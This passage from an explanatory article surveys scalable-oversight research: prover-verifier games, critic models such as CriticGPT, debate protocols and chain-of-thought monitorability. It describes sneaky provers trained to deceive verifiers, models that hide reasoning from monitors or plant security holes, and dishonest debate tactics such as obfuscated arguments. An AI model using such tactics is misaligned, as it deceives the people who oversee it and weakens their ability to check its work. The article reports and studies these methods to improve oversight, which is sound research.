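Reviewers would accept the same number of wrong solutions under the two real methods, because the correctness-only prover writes half as many but reviewers miss twice as large a share of them. This calculation is crude, because contractors judged only problems that each prover sometimes got wrong, and reviewers may miss wrong solutions more or less often than they reject right ones. But it shows that more legible solutions need not reduce the number of mistakes a user accepts if the model also makes more mistakes. The last row shows how much a method without the legibility tax could gain.

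Kirchner and colleagues think their measurement may overstate the legibility tax, because the prover had to solve the problem in the same text that it presented to the verifier. The rough work that helps a model find an answer may be hard to read, so keeping the text readable may leave too little room for it. They therefore suggested using a separate model to translate the solution into readable text, which would let the first model reason in any form.

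### A separate translator

Kim and Lee built this arrangement with much smaller models. They started from Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and worked in two stages:

1. They trained a solver on grade-school math problems, with a reward only for correct answers, and then stopped changing it.
2. They trained the translator. In its faithful role, it had to keep the solver's answer and convince a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters. In its sneaky role, it received the correct answer and had to argue for a different one.

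The game ran for eight rounds. On 1,024 test problems, the faithful translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so almost no accuracy was lost:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The first three rows are less impressive than they look, because the translator was given the solver's final answer and told to end with it, so it could keep the accuracy mostly by copying. Making the explanation easier to check is harder, and Kim and Lee did not test that with people.

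The 22.3% is also an uncertain measure of the tax. Their version of the ordinary game used different models and a modified reward, and gave the sneaky prover the correct answer. They stopped it after round 4, when the sneaky prover could no longer catch up with the helpful one. They also suggest that the ordinary prover may have done badly because it couldn't reason before starting its explanation. If so, letting a single model reason first might remove much of the tax without a translator.

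The sample solutions raise doubts about legibility. In one problem, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. The solver multiplies 42 by 3 to get 126, then adds 42 to get 168. After eight rounds, the faithful translator gives the two daily figures and then the answer, 168, without showing the addition. The sneaky translator gives the same two figures and answers 126.

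Kim and Lee describe the faithful version as getting "straight to the point". It is shorter, but it omits the addition of 42 and 126, the only step that separates it from the sneaky version. A reader can easily do that sum, but on a harder problem the missing step might be the one the reader needed to see. One example can't show how often this happens, but it is a reason to test translations on people before calling them legible.

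A faithful translator also has to keep the solver's answer and argue for it even when it is wrong, as it was on 43% of the test problems. In their proof, Kim and Lee acknowledge that the faithful and sneaky translators are then both trying to convince the verifier of a wrong answer. To discourage this, they penalized the faithful translator in training for being convincing when the solver is wrong. The method still depends on the verifier catching errors in solutions that the translator has tidied up.

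### Easy problems with known answers

The studies by Kirchner et al. and by Kim and Lee both used grade-school math problems, whose solutions follow a fairly standard form. A contractor with ten minutes could solve most of these problems without help. The 45-second limit therefore put contractors in the position of a reviewer who lacks time, like the tired reviewer of the /safedir function, rather than one who lacks the knowledge to understand a symbolic link. A clearer explanation may not be enough for a reviewer without that knowledge.

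Both games also needed problems with known correct answers, and neither team tested whether legible writing carries over to subjects without them. Kirchner and colleagues would like to try more difficult math and code, as well as less clear-cut material such as human preferences.

Some judgments, such as telling a cat from a dog or recognizing a face, may have no explanation that a person can check. A prover could describe the nose and eyes, but the reader would have little way to confirm that these features identify the person.

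### A legible solution and visible reasoning

Even a perfectly checkable solution may not show how the model reached its answer. Kirchner and colleagues note that legibility lets a reader verify that a solution is correct, whatever reasoning produced it. In high-stakes settings, they consider correctness more important than understanding the model.

Sometimes the model's reasoning matters too. Suppose a model writes a version of the /safedir function that compares whole folder names and handles symbolic links properly, with an explanation that a reviewer can confirm line by line. The explanation would be just as legible if the model had been careful only because it expected a test, and such a model might leave the same security hole open in code that nobody will test.

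A model in the prover-verifier game could satisfy the verifier with a clean argument that it constructed after finding the answer in some other way. To notice this, a reviewer would need to see the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates three properties of such text. It is legible if a person can follow it, has good coverage if it contains all the reasoning the model needed, and is faithful if it reflects the model's actual reasoning. The prover-verifier game rewards something close to legibility.

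In OpenAI's experiment, the solution and the chain of thought were the same text, so the game trained both at once. Kirchner and colleagues warn against doing this in general because any training pressure on the chain of thought may limit the model's accuracy and may make it more likely to hide its intentions. If a verifier penalizes reasoning that looks suspicious, a model can either reason differently or write down less of that reasoning.

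A separate translator avoids some of this pressure. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that training only a model's final output can still affect its chain of thought, because the same weights usually produce both. In Kim and Lee's design, the solver is fixed before the translator's training begins, so the game can't alter the solver's reasoning. A reviewer who wants to know how the solver reached its answer still has to read the solver's own text rather than the translation.

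In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI found that better pretraining and some architecture changes help models reason without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can also increase a model's control over what its chain of thought contains. The researchers expect both trends to make more capable models harder to monitor by reading their chains of thought.

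Training the chain of thought may not always do harm, however. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model for how well its chain of thought predicts its output, whereas a prover is rewarded for convincing a verifier. Their method uses no monitor that the model could learn to fool. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one that had learned to hide things from a monitor, and monitoring improved in all three.

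## Are critics and prover-verifier games forms of debate?

Critics and prover-verifier games borrow parts of debate, but neither is a debate in the 2018 sense. In debate, an opponent attacks an answer in front of a judge, the other side may reply, and training rewards the winner. CriticGPT also attacks an answer in front of a judge, but nobody replies, and OpenAI did not train it in competition with the model whose code it critiques. The prover-verifier game does train opponents against each other, but its sneaky prover tries to fool the judge and never points out mistakes in another model's solution.

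| Feature | Debate | CriticGPT | Prover-verifier game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed rewards | Yes, one side's win is the other's loss | No, people rate each critique on its merits | Yes, between the sneaky prover and the verifier |
| Opponent trained alongside | Yes, through self-play | No, but contractors plant bugs to get past it | Yes, prover and verifier train in turn |
| Judge sees both sides | Yes | Sees the answer and a critique, but no defense | No, sees one solution at a time |
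| Turns after the answer | Several, up to a limit | One | None |
| Known answers needed | No | No answer key, but mostly planted bugs | Yes |
| Where the contest takes place | In training, and optionally in use | Bug planting in training, critiques whenever someone reviews an answer | In training |

Irving and colleagues' method requires debate only during training, though they note that debaters could also simulate debates in use to strengthen their answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* likewise describes prover-verifier games as mainly a training device. A user of a model trained this way gets the helpful prover's solution, not the sneaky one's. A critique, however, has an effect only when a person or another model reads it.

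### What each judge sees

The function should open only files in /safedir, but it also opens files in /safedir_backup. In a debate about whether it is safe, the judge reads Alice's claim that it is, Bob's counterexample, Alice's objection that no such folder exists, and Bob's reply. Bob finds the flaw, and Alice tests whether it is real.

With a critic, the judge reads the function and a list of comments. CriticGPT's comment identifies the flaw, but the fix it recommends would still let a symbolic link through. An opponent in a debate could point this out, whereas here the judge has to notice it alone.

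OpenAI's prover-verifier experiments used only math problems, so the third version is hypothetical. The verifier receives one program with an explanation, and isn't told whether the prover was playing the helpful or the sneaky role. A sneaky prover might submit the faulty function and explain, correctly, that it converts every path to its full form, so two dots can't be used to leave the folder. Nobody mentions /safedir_backup, so the verifier will give the program a high score unless it spots that case itself. If the automated tests catch the hole, the next verifier will train on this program as an example of a wrong solution, but will have to work out for itself why it is wrong.

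The critic and the debating opponent both find the flaw for the judge. The sneaky prover instead makes the flaw harder to find, which is meant to make the next judge better at finding flaws.

### How far each method could reach in theory

Saunders and colleagues use complexity theory, the study of how much work different problems require, to compare which yes-or-no questions a person can settle with a model's help under such methods. They build on an analogy from the original debate paper, which treats the person as a procedure whose work can grow only moderately with the length of the question ("polynomial time"). The models have unlimited ability, but the person can't simply trust them.

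1. Imitation reaches P, the class of problems that are quick to solve. If a model learns by copying people's solutions, people have to be able to solve the problem.
2. Human evaluation reaches NP, the class in which a "yes" is quick to check once someone supplies the evidence. An example is "Does this function open any file outside /safedir?" A reviewer may never think of the right path, but can easily test one that a model suggests. In symbols, the question is ∃x H(q, x), or "is there an x that passes the person's check H for question q?"
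3. One layer of critique reaches the second level of what theorists call the polynomial hierarchy. An example is "Can anyone write this function in under 20 lines so that no path gets past it?" One model proposes a function x, but no single test can show that it blocks every path. A second model therefore looks for a path y that gets through, and the person tries it. The question has become ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), or "is there an x that passes the check for every y?"
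4. Each further layer adds a level. At the third level, a model criticizes the critique, and the person judges only that last objection.
5. Debate reaches PSPACE (everything solvable with a reasonable amount of memory), provided the number of turns can grow with the length of the question.

(NP has a mirror image, co-NP, in which a "no" is quick to check. Saunders and colleagues put human evaluation at the level of both.)

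An example from Irving and colleagues shows why the extra turns matter. Suppose Alice claims that there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. If Bob only objected that the total is wrong, the judge would have to count the primes to check. Instead, Alice has to say how many primes are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. Because her total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in two, and so on. After about ten splits they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to do some addition and check whether that number is prime. For the primes below a billion, about thirty splits would be enough.

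A single critique can't do this, because Bob's first objection ("your number for the upper half is wrong") is itself too hard for the judge to check. For the /safedir function, one critique is enough, because the judge can test Bob's path directly. Critics should therefore do best on problems whose flaws are easy to confirm once found, and full debate should have an advantage when the flaws themselves are disputable.

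People can also edit a model's answers and train the next model on the edited versions. Saunders and colleagues put this at the bottom level with imitation, because people have to supply the improvements themselves. They expect editing to become less useful as models become more powerful.

### Two-step debate and recursive reward modeling

Critics correspond to the second level, two-step debate, in which one model answers and another criticizes the answer. The answer counts as good if and only if the human judge does not accept the best critique of it.

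A perfect critic finds the best critique of an answer, so the person can learn about all possible critiques by judging that one. This works because a good answer survives every critique, and a bad answer has at least one that the person would accept. With an imperfect critic, an answer may pass just because the critic overlooked the flaw.

Recursive reward modeling (RRM) with two steps is also a search for an x that survives every y. Developers first train a critic, then have people use it to rate answers. Training then favors answers in which people can't find a flaw even with the critic's help.

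The two methods still give the person different jobs. In two-step debate, the person judges only the critique, and the verdict on the answer follows automatically. In RRM, the person also rates the answer. Suppose the strongest complaint about a sound version of the /safedir function is that it prints an unhelpful error message, and the reviewer agrees. Under a strict reading of two-step debate, the function fails. An RRM reviewer can accept the complaint and still give the function a high rating. The reviewer can also mark it down for a flaw that the critic missed. (When Saunders and colleagues tried an approximation of two-step debate on summaries, it picked out honest ones less reliably than the model's own critiqueability score.)

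Jan Leike, the lead author of the 2018 paper on RRM, has described the method as a game between a planner and a critic. Agent A₁ proposes a plan, x, and agent A₂ names the plan's largest weakness, y. A person judges the plan by whether y really is a weakness and how serious it is. Suppose the only verdicts are pass and fail, and let φ(x, y) mean that the plan passes. A₁ wins if φ(x, y) is true, and A₂ wins otherwise. A₁ is therefore trying to make ∃x ∀y φ(x, y) true, which is the formula for a two-turn debate.

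Leike sees the similarity to debate but lists some differences. The verdict does not have to be pass or fail, the person is more closely involved, and the agents' work is not limited to text.

CriticGPT is further from debate than Leike's game is. In Leike's game, A₂ wins exactly when the plan fails, so it gains nothing by admitting that a plan is sound. CriticGPT's reward came from people who rated its critiques and marked it down for inventing problems. Its comments also had no effect on the reward of the model whose code it reviewed. That would change if developers used ratings made with the critic's help to train the next coding model, which would then be rewarded for writing code that withstands criticism. McAleese and colleagues call critique "only the first step" of RRM and say they do not know whether it can be used effectively for RRM.

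### Where the prover-verifier game fits

Kirchner and colleagues say that their setup most resembles learning to check proofs for NP. The prover writes a solution, x, and the verifier checks it. This puts the game one level below critique, even though the game has a sneaky prover and CriticGPT has no trained opponent.

The sneaky prover does not add a level because it never responds to the helpful prover. It gives the verifier practice in rejecting bad solutions. In the complexity analogy, the check H is fixed and never makes a mistake, whereas in the prover-verifier game it is a small model that starts out easy to fool. The game uses the sneaky prover to train this model into the reliable judge assumed in the theory of debate. This seems worth doing, since a debate with a gullible judge may reward whichever side is more persuasive.

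### What the analogy leaves out

Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only" and do not expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. They argue that a limited judge need not limit what the models can learn, and that the only limits might be the models' capacity and developers' ability to train them.

That conclusion depends on perfect play. A real critic may fail to find the path into /safedir_backup, or may detect a problem without being able to describe it. Training may also produce arguments that usually win instead of the best possible ones. A method at a higher level could therefore do worse in practice than one at a lower level.

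The judge can also make mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* analyzes their effect when a person checks a claim over several rounds. Each extra round makes a false claim less likely to be accepted, but also gives a true claim another chance to be rejected. The probability of accepting a true claim is at least the product, over all rounds, of the chance that the model responds adequately and the person checks correctly. If that chance is 95% in each of ten rounds, this lower bound is only about 60%. Long debates may have a similar problem if the judge has to follow every turn correctly.

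The same paper uses the example of a conference schedule to help explain what an opponent contributes. An organizer wants to know whether the schedule has any conflicts. With no opponent, the organizer can check a requirement at random, such as whether a speaker is free at a certain time. If the schedule has 200 requirements and violates one of them, a single random check has a 0.5% chance of finding the problem. An opponent who knows about the conflict could point straight to it. But this depends on the opponent having noticed the conflict, while the random check works whatever the models know or say.

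### The case for calling them relatives of debate

*AI Safety via Debate* treats a system that points out flaws in answers as a step toward debate. By this account, critiquing an answer is a debate that stops after the first objection, whereas in a full debate that objection could itself be challenged.

CriticGPT's training also had an adversarial element, because the contractors who planted bugs had to keep finding new ways to beat the latest critic. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk about his former team's work at OpenAI, Leike (2024) described a natural next step in which developers train models to plant the flaws or to get around human oversight in other ways.

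The prover-verifier game already includes a sneaky prover trained to mislead the judge. Kirchner and colleagues call their setup "similar to single-turn simultaneous debate" because the helpful and sneaky provers try to convince the same judge of different answers. In that kind of debate, both sides argue once, at the same time, so neither can respond to the other.

### The case against

In a single-turn debate, the judge still sees both arguments, but the verifier scores each solution without seeing the other. For this reason, Kirchner and colleagues call their game more similar to consultancy, in which a judge hears one adviser who may be arguing for the wrong answer. The verifier's training does compare a correct solution with an incorrect one, but only by their scores afterward. Consultancy seems to describe what the judge sees more accurately, while debate better fits the provers' incentives.

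In his talk, Leike named two main differences between the game and debate. The provers never respond to each other, since the judge hears from just one of them, chosen at random. Their roles are also fixed in advance, so each can develop its own strategy.

In the 2018 version of debate, both agents are free to give the true answer. Prover-verifier games fix the roles, so the sneaky prover has to argue for a wrong answer however good the verifier becomes. Training therefore always produces a skilled deceiver alongside the helpful prover.

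The need for known answers is probably a bigger difference. In debate, the judge's verdict is the only training signal, so in principle debate can be used on questions that nobody can answer. The prover-verifier game and the later version by Kim and Lee both need an answer key. CriticGPT falls in between, because contractors know about the bug they planted but may not know what else is wrong with the program.

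CriticGPT lacks a different part of debate. The model that wrote the code can't defend it, so only the reviewer has a reason to expose a bug that the critic invented. The coding model also isn't trained against the critic, so it isn't rewarded for avoiding the flaws that the critic finds. Two-step RRM would fix this second problem, but the coding model still couldn't defend its code.

### Sneaky provers as opponents for critics

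Kirchner and colleagues suggest combining the methods by having a sneaky prover produce flawed solutions for training critics. The prover would replace the contractors who inserted errors for CriticGPT's training, and it could produce new errors as the critic improved.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SPC*, built a game along these lines, partly inspired by OpenAI's. They trained two copies of a model with 7 billion parameters, a "sneaky generator" and a critic, on solutions to math problems:

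1. A program picks one step from a correct solution.
2. The generator chooses one of five common types of error and rewrites the step to include it.
3. The model that wrote the solution tries several times to finish it from the original step, and several times from the altered one. The program keeps the pair only if the original leads to the right answer at least 75% of the time and the altered step never does.
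4. The critic reads the altered step and judges whether it is correct. If it catches the error, it receives +1 and the generator −1. If it is fooled, the rewards are reversed.

The critic also sees unaltered steps, so it can't do well by rejecting everything. Over two rounds of reinforcement learning, its accuracy rose from 70.8% to 77.7% on ProcessBench, a test of human-checked reasoning steps, and from 71.0% to 75.8% on a second such test.

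The contest worked better when the generator and critic were evenly matched. The generator started out weaker than the critic and fell further behind after one round of training. For the second round, Chen and colleagues therefore had the new generator play against the old critic, and used those games to train the next critic.

This game gives the critic an opponent with directly opposed rewards, which CriticGPT did not have. But it needs problems with known answers, since step 3 depends on whether the solver reaches the right one. Step 3 is also an imperfect test, because a valid but confusing reasoning step might lead the solver to a wrong answer every time. And the reward depends on the critic's verdict, so a critic can earn it by rejecting a bad reasoning step for the wrong reason. An opponent that could reply might expose this, but the game ends with the critique.

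### Critics of critics

A second critic could also supply the missing reply by reviewing the first critic's objections. Saunders and colleagues describe this as the third level of their hierarchy, where people evaluate critiques of critiques.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether people find this easier than judging the original answers. They gave 32 participants multiple-choice questions. One group answered without help, a second first read two other people's answers, and a third first read two answers and two critiques of them. On high school math, accuracy was 66% in the first group, 83% in the second and 91% in the third.

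Some of the improvement comes from combining more people's work. To control for this, Wen and colleagues compared a critique of critiques with a majority vote among ordinary critics that took about the same total effort. On the math questions, the vote scored 87%, lower than the critique of critiques. On an English reading test, the two methods scored almost the same (60.9% against 60.8%). Each test had only 64 questions, so small differences mean little.

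The advantage was weaker when AI models wrote the answers and critiques. On harder math questions, people were right 44% of the time alone and 69% of the time after reading two answers from Qwen2.5-72B. Critiques added little. Accuracy was 70% when people also read two critiques, and it fell to 66% when they read critiques of those critiques as well. None of the critics had an incentive to defeat another, though, so this is only indirect evidence about debate.

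Training can provide such incentives. Shao and colleagues used a second model to keep their proof critic from inventing flaws. They also alternated between improving the critic and using it to train the model that writes the proofs. Their system therefore has a check on the critique and an author that learns from criticism, both of which CriticGPT lacked. But the second model judges the critique and does not argue for the proof.

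### The mind-changing game

Kirchner and colleagues also propose a longer prover-verifier game for yes-or-no questions, called a "mind-changing" game. A single prover argues for "yes", then for "no", then for "yes" again, each time trying as hard as it can to change the verifier's mind. The verifier can still see all the earlier arguments.

With the /safedir function, the prover might first show that the two-dot attack fails, which should raise the verifier's confidence that the function is safe. It would then have to argue the opposite, and its strongest argument is the path into /safedir_backup. When it has to defend the function again, it has no good answer, so the verifier's confidence should stay low.

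This would restore much of what the original game leaves out. The verifier would see both sides, the prover could respond to the previous argument each turn, and it would have a reason to reveal a flaw it had just concealed. Kirchner and colleagues expect that several rounds of interaction would let the verifier learn from far fewer examples, but they left the idea for future work. As with debate, it would help only if the prover can state the decisive flaw and the verifier can tell real objections from invented ones.

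## Why did OpenAI build critics instead of full debate?

Remarks by OpenAI's researchers suggest that they saw critics as an easier place to start than full debate. A critic could help people while it was still unreliable, and the language models of the time could do little beyond writing critiques. Staff changes and the needs of OpenAI's products probably mattered too, but that is an inference. OpenAI does not appear to have published any statement rejecting debate.

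### A simulated debate about summaries

The most direct evidence is an experiment in an appendix to the 2022 critique paper. Saunders and colleagues wanted to know whether two-step debate, in which a person judges only the best critique of an answer, would give a better training signal than people's direct verdicts. They simulated such a debate with the models they already had:

1. They took pairs of summaries, one honest and one that a person had written to mislead. They therefore knew the right choice without relying on anyone to spot the flaw.
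2. Their largest model wrote several critiques of each summary.
3. The model's helpfulness score, which estimates whether a critique points out a real shortcoming, stood in for the human judge. The highest-scoring critique counted against the summary.
4. The summary with the weaker case against it won.

The alternative was the critiqueability score, the model's direct estimate that a summary contains a flaw, which needs no critique at all.

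The simulated debate picked the honest summary more often as the number of critiques grew, but it never matched the direct score and seemed to be leveling off below it. Saunders and colleagues concluded that a naive two-step debate would probably work less well for this task than ordinary training on human ratings.

One likely reason is that the helpfulness score measures whether a complaint is valid, not how much it matters. In the paper's samples, the complaint that "principals" should be "principles" scored as high as 0.73. Another summary included a claim, unsupported by the article, that a city was using a Navy ship to move people away from coronavirus hotspots, and the critique pointing this out scored 0.78. A judge relying on these scores would treat a spelling mistake and an invented fact as almost equally bad. If the model writes enough critiques, even an honest summary will probably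 receive a valid complaint about something trivial. Saunders and colleagues mention this weakness and expect a model trained to score severity to do better.

They also warn that larger models might change the result, and that summaries may be the wrong test. People judge summaries fairly well, and their errors may come mostly from occasional carelessness, which averages out over enough data. Debate should help more when most people miss the same flaw. The experiment also didn't train any debaters, so it gives little evidence of how well a critic would do after learning to win.

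Saunders and colleagues still thought the result might mean debate is harder to start with than recursive reward modeling (RRM), in which people use assistants to rate answers. Two-step debate depends on a single critique, so it needs a reliable way to choose and judge that critique. In RRM, a person can read several critiques and ignore the bad ones. Another result in the paper supports this: people who saw eight critiques of each answer picked better answers than people who saw only the one the model ranked best of eight.

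### Leike's reasons for starting with critics

Jan Leike led this work at OpenAI. In July 2023 the company announced Superalignment, a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever that aimed to work out within four years how to align AI far smarter than people. In a forum thread about the announcement, the researcher Wei Dai asked whether debate and recursive reward modeling were still OpenAI's main approach, and why outside interest in debate seemed to have faded.

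Leike replied that OpenAI planned to continue with these directions (*All of janleike's Comments + Replies*). His best guess about the silence was that few people wanted to run more toy tasks or experiments with only human debaters, and that language models had not been good enough for much beyond writing critiques. He wrote that OpenAI had tried going further "a little bit" in the early days of GPT-4, but he did not say what happened. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 debate paper, wrote in the same thread that his main regret was working on such methods too early, with GPT-3.

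This is the closest thing to an official explanation, and it attributes the choice to the limits of the models at the time rather than to debate itself. Leike said something similar that month on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP. In the episode, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, he describes a critic as the simplest kind of assistant and the next step up from RLHF. In his July 2024 talk, after he had moved to Anthropic, Leike said that the CriticGPT team took one of the simplest possible oversight techniques to see how far they could push it.

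An earlier talk, Leike's *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, explains why he wanted something simple. Proposals for scalable oversight were still mostly ideas, and he wanted to build prototypes and measure them. His preferred test was to plant a flaw in an answer, then compare how often people find it with and without help. Researchers could test debate this way too, so the test does not favor critics. But a critic is simpler to build, and the 2022 critics had already helped labelers find more flaws. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022) says this result greatly increased his optimism about recursive reward modeling (RRM).

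Leike's goal also made it less urgent to supervise the harder tasks that a long debate could reach. He wanted to train an AI system that could do alignment research, and thought RRM only had to scale far enough to supervise much of that work. In the earlier talk, he sorted tasks into levels. People can judge level-one tasks alone, and level-two tasks with help from an assistant that does only level-one work. Writing a large program might be a level-two task, if a person can confirm each bug that a critic reports. When an audience member suggested that level two might be enough, Leike agreed that it would "get us very far".

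All this depends on alignment research being easier to judge than to do. In a 2022 post, Leike cites as evidence an experiment at the AI conference NeurIPS, where papers typically take more than 1,000 hours to write and perhaps 12 hours to review. Separate committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper. This evidence is weaker than it seems. Because NeurIPS rejects most papers, two committees that rejected the same share at random would also agree more than half the time. Two committees can also agree and both be wrong.

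In the CriticGPT paper, McAleese and colleagues give another reason for working on code review. Earlier tests of methods like debate mostly used multiple-choice questions about short science fiction stories that the judges had not read. They call this toy setting invaluable for early research but argue that oversight methods now have to be shown to work on realistic tasks. They therefore chose a more realistic task and a simpler exchange, a single critique, which they concede may be much weaker than debate.

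### The obfuscated arguments problem

OpenAI kept working on debate after 2018. Barnes and Christiano, both then at the company, tested it with human debaters and judges, often on physics questions. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes several dishonest tactics and the rules they added to stop them. For example, a debater could say something ambiguous and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. Their remedy was to save a copy of the debater at the time of the statement, so that the opponent could question the copy later. The copy would not know how the debate had continued, so it couldn't change its answers to fit.

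They found no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater makes a long argument that contains an error, but neither side knows where. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but can't point to the faulty step.

Their simplest example asks whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, has any prime factors. It does, and mathematical tests can show this without finding them. The honest debater presents such a test and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues:

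1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. It has no prime factor above X.
3. Therefore it has no prime factors.

At least one of the first two claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which. Anyone who could always tell could keep narrowing the range until they found a factor, and nobody is known to have factored this number. Meanwhile, the dishonest debater can claim that the honest proof also has a wrong step that is hard to identify. If the judge checks a few steps of either argument, those steps will almost certainly all be true.

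Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a careful judge. Checking the proof is much easier than factoring the number, so a failure to find an error counts for something in the first case and very little in the second. The physics debates worried them more. They found that a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every physics question they studied, roughly as follows:

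1. Choose a subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong.
2. Argue that the subclaim is true and supports your answer.
3. Defend the subclaim in the same way, and repeat.

After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough plausible false assumptions to support almost anything. Honest arguments could look much like those built on false assumptions. The researchers mapped out two honest arguments and found about 30 steps in each, with less than half of the argument written down. To favor the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step.

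Limits on the debaters' computing power undermine the main theoretical advantage of debate. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, debate can reach PSPACE, far above a single critique. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters can do only a moderate amount of computation, a judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, which covers roughly the questions with a proof that a fast checker can verify using some randomness. MA is close to NP, the level a person can reach by checking an answer without a critic.

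### Do obfuscated arguments also defeat critics?

A critic faces much the same difficulty as the honest debater. The theory of critique assumes that the critic finds the best objection to an answer, but it can't do this when the argument is obfuscated. It would give the answer a high critiqueability score without being able to write a specific objection, which is a discriminator-critique gap.

In his 2022 post, Leike replied that a critic can at least point out that evidence is missing. Suppose a model writes code that depends on a certain number being prime. If the model used a standard test, it can explain the test to a person, who can accept the result. If it relied on an intuition it can't explain, the critic can say so and the developers can throw the code away. They might have to use a slower program instead, even if the intuition was right.

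This makes obfuscation less dangerous but does not remove the problem. The developers also have to decide when a long argument has enough evidence behind it, and the physics debates suggest that people find this hard. If they reject every argument that might hide an error, they will lose a lot of correct work.

Leike doubted that obfuscated arguments mattered much in practice. If they were common, he reasoned, his team should have seen large discriminator-critique gaps. The gap in the 2022 paper was "surprisingly small", and later attempts to find a clean example, including on code, had failed. In the 2023 thread he wrote that he didn't understand why obfuscated arguments had changed so many people's minds. He had never seen good reason to think that debate or RRM would work indefinitely, and he expected no serious obstacle for a while in the alignment research he cared about. Christiano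 agreed that there was little sign yet of a practical problem for modestly superhuman systems, but he thought obfuscation was a big part of the difficulty later on.

Obfuscated arguments therefore probably weren't the reason OpenAI chose critics. The head of the team didn't regard such arguments as a near-term obstacle, and using critics wouldn't have avoided the problem anyway.

His evidence is also dated, because the 2026 tests on university-level proofs did find such a gap in leading models, though luck may explain part of it. In the AXRP interview, Leike argued that if a model planted a security hole, a copy of that model would presumably know the hole could be there, so a small gap would be reassuring. That may hold for deliberate sabotage, but a model can make an obfuscated argument without knowing where the error is, so its copy may be no better at finding the error.

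### Prover-estimator debate

Researchers at Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute later changed the rules of debate to deal with the problem. In the version that Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) propose in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Bob no longer has to find the faulty step:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
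3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches something a person can judge.

Suppose Alice's argument needs ten subclaims, one of them is false, and nobody knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, that subclaim will be true nine times out of ten, just as Bob predicted, so on average she gains nothing. Bob's estimates also imply that about one of the ten is false, so the argument fails.

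If all ten subclaims are true and Alice can show it, 90% is too low for each of them, and she can win by challenging any one. But if her argument needs 1,000 subclaims, Bob can defeat it even when it is correct by giving each subclaim a 99.9% chance of being true. Each estimate is off by only a tenth of a percentage point, so Alice gains very little by challenging one, yet together the estimates imply that about one subclaim is false.

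Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of subclaims must not have a large effect on the conclusion. They prove that an honest prover with a stable argument, made of subclaims it can solve, can always win. An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover even when the argument is unstable, with about as much computation as the prover uses. (An earlier version of the paper had an error in the main theorem, because it defined stability wrongly. The July 2026 version corrects it.)

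Like Leike's critic, this kind of debate rejects some correct work to avoid accepting flawed work. That could be a serious problem in computer security, where a single bad check can be enough to let an intruder in. An argument that the /safedir function is safe because each of 50 checks is perfect would be unstable. It would be more stable if the program also ran under an account with no permission to read other folders, since an error in one check would then do less harm. Brown-Cohen and colleagues similarly say that in code review, Alice needs good enough test coverage that her code probably works even if Bob doubts each individual test.

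A later protocol, from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), strengthens these guarantees. Bob may either show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or pick a subclaim to debate further. Suppose both sides agree that a claim is true if most published papers on the subject support it, and Alice lists two-thirds of them as supporting it. If the claim is false, at most half do, so she must be wrong about at least one-sixth of all the papers. If Bob checks one paper at random from her list, he has a chance of at least (1/6) / (2/3), or 25%, of catching a false entry. If she lists only 50 of 99 papers, one false entry would change the result and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it, so he can instead object that the argument is too sensitive.

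Bob's chance of following a false claim to the bottom shrinks with each level of debate. If he has a 25% chance at each of three levels, his overall chance is at least 1 in 64, so the debate has to run many times. That is still far better than checking everything, since 99 subclaims at each of three levels would make 970,299 in total.

In this protocol, honest play is the best strategy for both sides on every question, whatever the other side does. The earlier protocol protected against dishonest provers only on average, and Bob's winning strategy could depend on Alice's in complicated ways. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it treats human judgment as a black box, asking for verdicts without using any pattern in how people reach them. To cover more kinds of argument, researchers would have to know more about how people judge.

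Both papers prove theorems about idealized debaters and do not train language models to debate. They also came too late to affect OpenAI's choice in 2022, but they weaken the case for giving up on debate today because of obfuscation.

### Staff, products and the Superalignment team

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who wrote the 2018 debate paper, had all left OpenAI by the time it published its first critics in June 2022. Irving had gone to DeepMind and Amodei had co-founded Anthropic. Christiano was at the Alignment Research Center by December 2021, when Filan (2021) interviewed him. Barnes was still at OpenAI in April 2021, when she discussed her work on debate with Filan (2021).

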